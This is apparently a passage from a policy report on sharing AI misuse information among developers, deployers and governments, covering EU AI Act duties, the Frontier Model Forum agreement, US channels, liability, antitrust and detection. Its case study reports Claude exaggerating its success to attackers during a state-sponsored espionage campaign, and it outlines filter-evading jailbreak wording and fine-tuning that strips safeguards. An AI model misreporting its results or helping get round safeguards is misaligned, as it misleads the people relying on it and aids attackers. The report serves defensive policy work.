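| *Down:* safeguards, and steps for deployers | Initial developer | Fine-tuners, application developers, deployers | Release, or a change to a safeguard | Steps public; weak points only to firms that need them |
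| *Up:* misuse reports | Deployers, platforms, users | Initial developer | Someone discovers misuse | Private, without unnecessary personal data |
| *Up:* usage evidence | Deployers, hosting platforms | Initial developer | Regular intervals, or a sudden change | Totals and patterns, not conversations |
| *Up:* model flaws | Anyone who finds one | Every developer whose model has the flaw | Discovery | Private until fixed |
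| *Sideways:* threat profiles | Developers, government | Other developers, platforms, the public | A new kind of threat | Outline public; sensitive parts restricted |
| *Sideways:* verified incidents | Developers, platforms | Victims, authorities, other developers, incident databases | The sender confirms the facts | Victims and authorities first, a public version later |

### What developers tell the companies downstream

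Objective 7 of the NIST draft has three parts. The first is a public transparency report, which the developer updates with each major version of the model. It covers the methods and results of the developer's tests, the safeguards on each distribution channel, the choice of training data, and the steps downstream companies should take. The second is more detailed information for other developers and deployers, including at least the records NIST requested under the other objectives. The third is a set of reports on verified misuse.

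A single page might have been enough for the two fine-tuners. On it, the developer could have reported that the original model answered 2% of a set of harmful requests, and that the rate rose to 30% after ordinary fine-tuning in the developer's own trials. It could also have explained where to download the requests to repeat the test. The developer should also have listed the safeguards that came with the weights. If it measured the 2% with a filter running on its own servers, the figure is a poor guide to how a downloaded copy behaves.

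The institute asked for the more detailed sharing only "as appropriate", but the EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. Under Article 53(1)(b), a model provider must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation has to give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

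- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system that can include it
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and the methods of distribution
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools, instructions and software that a company needs to integrate the model, and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software
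- where applicable, the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the provider selected it

Of the items listed in Annex XII, only the acceptable use policy deals directly with misuse. The list doesn't mention refusal tests, known jailbreaks or the effect of fine-tuning on safeguards. A photo-editing firm could receive everything on it and still not know whether the model undresses people on request. The firm could argue that nobody understands a model's limits well without this information, and the article's general wording supports that argument, but a provider that wants to disclose as little as possible will cite the list.

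The Act also exempts many open models. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it, does not have to give downstream companies this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The large company's model in the fraud case is below the compute threshold for systemic risk, so with the right licence the company would probably have had no obligations to anyone under this article. Even without the exemption, the two fine-tuners could not have relied on the article, because they published a model, not a system.

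The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 adds some procedures for the providers that sign it. A signatory publishes a contact address for downstream companies and gives them the parts of its documentation intended for them. If a company needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory answers within 14 days, unless the circumstances are exceptional. A standard form shows which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to downstream companies.

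Fourteen days is reasonable for a firm planning a product, but far too long during an incident. Grok's account posted 4.4 million images in nine days. Under the Code, signatories whose models pose systemic risk also give the most relevant material, a description of their safety tests and safeguards, to the AI Office. They publish a summary only as far as others need it to assess or reduce systemic risks. The regulator therefore learns much more about how the safeguards performed than the companies that rely on them do.

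### What deployers tell developers

Much less law covers information passing in the opposite direction, back to developers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wanted distribution channels to monitor for misuse and developers to track real incidents with cloud companies, content platforms, researchers and the police. For open-weight models, it suggested that developers keep some way to hear about misuse and work with hosting platforms against versions built for misuse.

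Suppose the photo-editing firm notices that 40 accounts have used the same odd wording to get past its filter, and that the wording worked in 300 of 2,000 attempts. A useful report to the developer includes the wording, the dates, the model version, the number of attempts and how many succeeded, and whether the firm's own filter was on. The developer doesn't need the photos or the users' names. The developer can then search for the same wording in requests from its other customers, which the firm can't do. If 500 other applications use the model, one report may protect all of them.

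The firm has little reason to send the report, because it pays for the work and most of the benefit goes to other companies. It may also worry that the developer will see 2,000 attempts at making fake nudes and suspend its account. The developer could promise that an honest report will not in itself count against the customer, much like the safe harbours that researchers want. It could also tell the firm what it did with the report, because people tend to stop reporting when they hear nothing back.

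The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require deployers to tell the system's provider about serious incidents, but not to tell whoever trained the underlying model. The Code asks signatories to tell downstream companies and users about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents, which makes reporting easier but doesn't require it.

### The sharing agreement between developers

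*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three activities. Sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and it runs in several directions. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it, though developers sometimes use the word for any exchange of bad news. Response is the work of containing the damage, and a state that receives every incident report on time may still have nobody able to do it.

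The Forum runs the main sharing channel among developers. Its member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and as of May 2026 the participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws*, such as jailbreaks or ways of poisoning training data.
- *Threats*, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how.
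- *Capabilities of concern*, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own.

The agreement also limits the receiver to nine uses of the information, all related to safety and security, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that learns of a jailbreak in a rival's model can therefore train its own model to resist it, but can't advertise the rival's weakness.

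Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer requests that could come from either a scientist or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing those answers. It reports that the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms.

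There is little evidence for this. The Forum has published no count of the items shared, no example of a safeguard that improved as a result and no figure for how long a warning takes to arrive. It has good reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from a yearly total and a typical delay. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the channel is busy or carries only a few messages a year.

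Membership is also narrow. xAI, which made Grok, and Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3, don't take part, and neither do fine-tuners, hosting platforms or ordinary deployers. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to publish. It defends the narrow scope by saying that the people who receive the information are the ones building the fixes, and it warns that a broader channel could bury them in low-value messages. That is a fair reason to keep a collection of bioweapons jailbreaks among six companies, but a weaker reason to leave out the bank-letter phrasing, which small deployers could block with a simple filter if they knew about it.

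### Federal channels in the United States

American companies in many industries already exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A hospital that discovers an attack tells the health-sector ISAC, which alerts other hospitals. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director were to establish it.

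The AI information-sharing centre doesn't appear to have opened. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described it as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

Some people think the country doesn't need a new centre for sharing AI threat information. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published soon after the plan by the information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using the existing centres. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, agrees. He told a House subcommittee in June that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating institutions from scratch (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues instead for a new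 "AI threat fusion center".

The existing centres seem the better choice for cyberattacks, because hospitals already read their alerts and are unlikely to care whether a person or a model wrote the malware. They are less suited to jailbreaks that help with nerve agents, which concern few companies outside AI. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop that policymakers still have to learn which AI threats are really different, and that they may find "phishing is still phishing".

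In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury that collects software vulnerabilities found with AI and helps decide which to fix first. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a formal way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share such findings. Gold Eagle can take a report of a vulnerability that a model found in a hospital's software, but it doesn't seem to be meant for reports of misuse, such as someone using a chatbot to write fraudulent letters.

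Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything, and at its launch the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide which patches matter most.

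Two other channels overlap with it. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook on how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency, and what it will do with the information. In October 2026, Trump announced the White House's AI task force, which is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found that CISA, the agency with the most obvious experience of this work, had no visible role in the project. Deployers that uncover misuse still have no single federal office to report it to.

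### The Claude Code espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers. It concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using the tool to break into other organisations' computers. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic published its account on 13 November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

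The case shows how much the value of a warning depends on who receives it and when.

| Who learned of it | When | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected organisations | During the ten days after detection, "as appropriate" | Look for intruders, change passwords, find out what the group took |
| Authorities | During the same ten days | Investigate the group and warn other likely targets |
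| Industry partners | Anthropic gives no date | Search their own records for the same group |
| The public | 13 November, about two months after detection | Review their defences; look for similar activity |

Anthropic also closed the accounts as it identified them and improved the classifiers used to detect cyberattacks. It could do this without waiting for others because it runs the model on its own servers.

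Some of the delay was probably unavoidable. According to Anthropic's full report, Claude often exaggerated its success, for instance by presenting public information as secret or listing passwords that didn't work. An investigator who believed the records would have told some organisations that they had lost data when they had not. So Anthropic had to check which break-ins were real, and it confirmed only a handful.

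The phrase "as appropriate" doesn't make clear whether Anthropic told all of the roughly 30 targets, including those the group failed to get into. Those targets would still want to know, because the group might try again by other means. Anthropic also didn't name its industry partners, so outsiders can't tell whether the warning went through the Forum's channel.

The partners mattered because Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude. It suspected that attackers were using other companies' models in similar ways, but it couldn't check. Another developer could have checked its own models if it had received enough detail to recognise the group.

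The published version has little of that detail. It contains no internet addresses, file fingerprints or other technical traces that a hospital could search for on its own network. Anthropic may have shared such traces in private, and publishing them would have shown the group what to change. Without them, the public report was mainly useful for explaining the threat. It first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and a security team that set its alarms for that rate would have missed the attack. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

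All of this was voluntary. Even under the definitions California, New York and Illinois have since adopted, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the campaign, because nobody died, nobody stole the model's weights and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

Anthropic published threat reports in August 2025 and September 2026. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a threat library run by a German research institute, links to both and to Anthropic's report on that campaign. It tags the 2026 report with 37 of the code names Anthropic gives to the groups it tracks. Google's threat intelligence team publishes similar reports. Meserole relied on both companies' work when he told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents in cyberattacks.

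Policymakers get much of what they know about misuse from developers' reports, and each developer chooses which cases to describe. A developer that finds many cases may have a worse problem than its rivals, or just a better team looking for misuse. Unless readers know how hard each company searched, one that publishes nothing will appear safest.

### Privacy, trade secrets and dangerous detail

Three of the obstacles to sharing information depend on how much of it the receiver needs. A misuse report may contain a victim's photograph or a suspect's private conversations. Test results may reveal how a company trained its model. A description of a jailbreak may teach someone else to use it.

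When companies share information about misuse, they can usually leave out names and describe only the pattern of misuse. But if two companies want to find out whether the same person has accounts with both, they need to compare something that identifies the person, such as a phone number. To protect the numbers, they can compare fingerprints, which are random-looking text calculated from each number with a secret key. Preferably, a third party holds the key and only tells the companies when two fingerprints match. Without a secret key, a computer that tries a billion numbers a second could calculate the fingerprints of all 10 billion ten-digit numbers in ten seconds and use them to look up the originals. A match should lead to a closer look, not an automatic ban by the second company, since the first company may have been wrong.

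Companies can protect trade secrets more easily than they sometimes suggest. A deployer needs to know how often and under what conditions a model refuses harmful requests, not how the developer taught it to refuse. The AI Act allows providers to protect confidential information in the documentation they give to downstream companies, and the Forum's members rely on the limits on use. But the receiver can't check a result without seeing how the developer obtained it. An outside evaluator or auditor can check it on the receiver's behalf.

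Warnings that contain dangerous detail need a different version for each audience. Developers whose models are vulnerable to the same dangerous jailbreak need the exact wording, but a deployer may only need an updated filter, and the public only needs to know that the flaw exists and whether the developers have fixed it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise accepted that companies should not share every threat profile widely, and advised them to weigh the danger against the benefits of openness for each group of recipients. Writing three versions takes longer than writing one, and someone has to judge which recipients are trustworthy. Small firms will often end up with the shortest version.

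### Incompatible formats

The need for the common report format that the institute recommended grows quickly with the number of companies. If ten companies each use their own format and every pair exchanges reports, they need a separate translation for each pair:

- separate formats: 10 × 9/2 = 45 translations
- one common format: 10 translations, one for each company

With 50 companies the numbers are 1,225 and 50.

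A common format also has to define its terms. Anthropic calls the group in the espionage case GTG-1002, but another company that has seen the same people may use a different name, so a reader could count one group as two. The word "incident" needs a definition too. If a user tries 2,000 times to generate a fake nude and fails, one company might record 2,000 incidents, another might record one, and a third might record none because its filter worked. The total from their reports would depend more on how each company counts than on how much misuse occurred.

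A standard that requires every detail could be as bad as having no standard, since a small deployer won't fill in 60 fields. Five or six compulsory fields would cover most cases: the model and version, the dates, the kind of harm, the number of attempts and successes, the safeguards in place, and how the sender verified the report. Developers could add other details later if an investigation needs them.

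### Fear of liability

A company that discloses an attack creates evidence that could be used against it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants expect penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also wants governments to ensure that joining a sharing forum doesn't by itself trigger a duty to report.

The United States has dealt with this partly through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, and covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. These protections expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. Banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul,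 who chairs the committee responsible, has held out for a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

Companies that run critical infrastructure have already lost a second protection. The Department of Homeland Security's old council for discussing threats with them shielded participants from liability, so executives could talk about incidents without risking antitrust or regulatory action. The department has now set up a new council that lacks this shield, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

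On 12 November, Trump's AI task force discussed how to get infrastructure companies to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). It also discussed national standards for developers' incident reports.

Companies could abuse a broad shield. A developer that left its filter off for a month might disclose this in a confidential forum and then argue that nobody may use the fact against it. The law can prevent this by protecting only the warning, not the conduct it describes. A victim's lawyer could not quote the warning that the developer sent to its rivals, but could still use other records to prove that the filter was off. The Forum's point about reporting duties has a similar answer. If an event is serious enough that the law requires a report, the developer should have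 to file one even if it has already told its competitors.

The 2015 law would also leave gaps if Congress renewed it unchanged, because it concerns cybersecurity. It might cover a jailbreak that makes a model write malware, but probably not one that helps with a biological weapon or a fake nude.

### Antitrust

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, so lawyers worry when rival companies meet in private. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

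Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk with each other about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Meserole had also asked for guidance on antitrust, export controls, and when the government might have to publish what companies tell it in confidence.

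A ruling in the lawsuit might have little bearing on the exchange of jailbreaks or warnings about attackers, since the lawsuit is about neither. Two developers can fix the same flaw without any loss to customers. But if the developers agree to delay their next models, even for good reasons, customers may well lose out because they wait longer and have fewer products to choose from. A waiver would therefore matter much more for a joint slowdown than for the kind of sharing described here.

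The Forum's third category is the hardest to classify. If one company tells five rivals that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, it warns them of a danger their own models may soon pose, but it also reveals how far ahead it is. The company could reduce this problem by describing the capability and the test without the release date, price or training method, and by sending the information through the Forum's staff and lawyers instead of directly to a rival's product team.

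Guidance that lists such precautions would probably be enough for sharing information about flaws and threats. It would be quicker than a waiver and harder to misuse. Under a loosely worded waiver, six large companies could agree on "safety" requirements that smaller competitors can't afford, with less risk of being challenged in court.

### Detection where attacks land

Even perfect information sharing between developers does not prevent misuse of a model that someone runs at home. Princeton CITP (2024) argued in its comments to NIST that many of the best defences belong at the "attack surface", the place where an attacker uses the model's output. For disinformation this is usually a social network, and for cyberattacks it may be the code that runs a power station. CITP wanted developers to identify the attack surfaces for each main threat and give the people who run them detection tools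 and early access to new models.

One example is a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's text so that a detector can recognise it later. A developer may not want to publish the detector, because attackers could use it to check whether they had removed the pattern. But the developer could still give the detector to social networks, which would use it to find automated accounts.

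Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of fraudulent letters come from models with a watermark and that an email company's detector recognises 80% of those. The bank separately holds large first payments to new accounts for a day, which stops half of all the frauds that reach it:

- letters the detector recognises = 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%
- frauds that get past both = 0.52 × 0.5 = 26%

This assumes that the two defences work independently. The detector alone would miss more than half the letters, mainly because it can't recognise text from models without a watermark. Princeton CITP conceded that sophisticated attackers can switch to open-weight models, but expected detection to work against people with fewer resources. The real bank may also write its letters with the same model, so a watermark proves only that AI wrote the text. The email company would have to combine the watermark with other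 signs, such as a sender's address that doesn't belong to the bank.

Banks now face a version of this problem with AI agents. In November, a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) described how major banks had found unauthorised agents in customers' accounts and sometimes couldn't tell whether the customer or a criminal had sent them. The bank can see the agent's activity but not its instructions. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer has the instructions but doesn't know which visits the customer approved. To determine who sent the agent, the two would have to share this information within minutes.

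Early access to models helps more with software. If a hospital's supplier can search its code with a new model before criminals get it, the supplier can fix some of the security holes first. Meserole points to programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that give trusted defenders early access. In September 2026, the non-profit Center for Internet Security started a pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments, many of which have fewer than five people working on security, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026).

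In their letter to the task force, the senators note that organisations can take weeks or months to test and install a fix for a security hole across connected systems. If a utility gets a model 30 days before the public does but needs 60 days to install its patches, it is still exposed for a month after the public release. It therefore needs a temporary way to block attacks as well as a list of its weaknesses. The senators asked for both, and wanted the tools to reach small businesses as well as banks and hospitals.

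Small organisations may need the help most. Meserole expects attackers to turn to water companies, clinics and local governments that were not worth a skilled hacker's time before AI made attacks easier. The developers he represents have a commercial reason to agree with him, because they sell the defensive tools, and they decide who gets early access. A large bank has a security team that can apply for access and use it well, while a water company with one IT technician may not know the programme exists.
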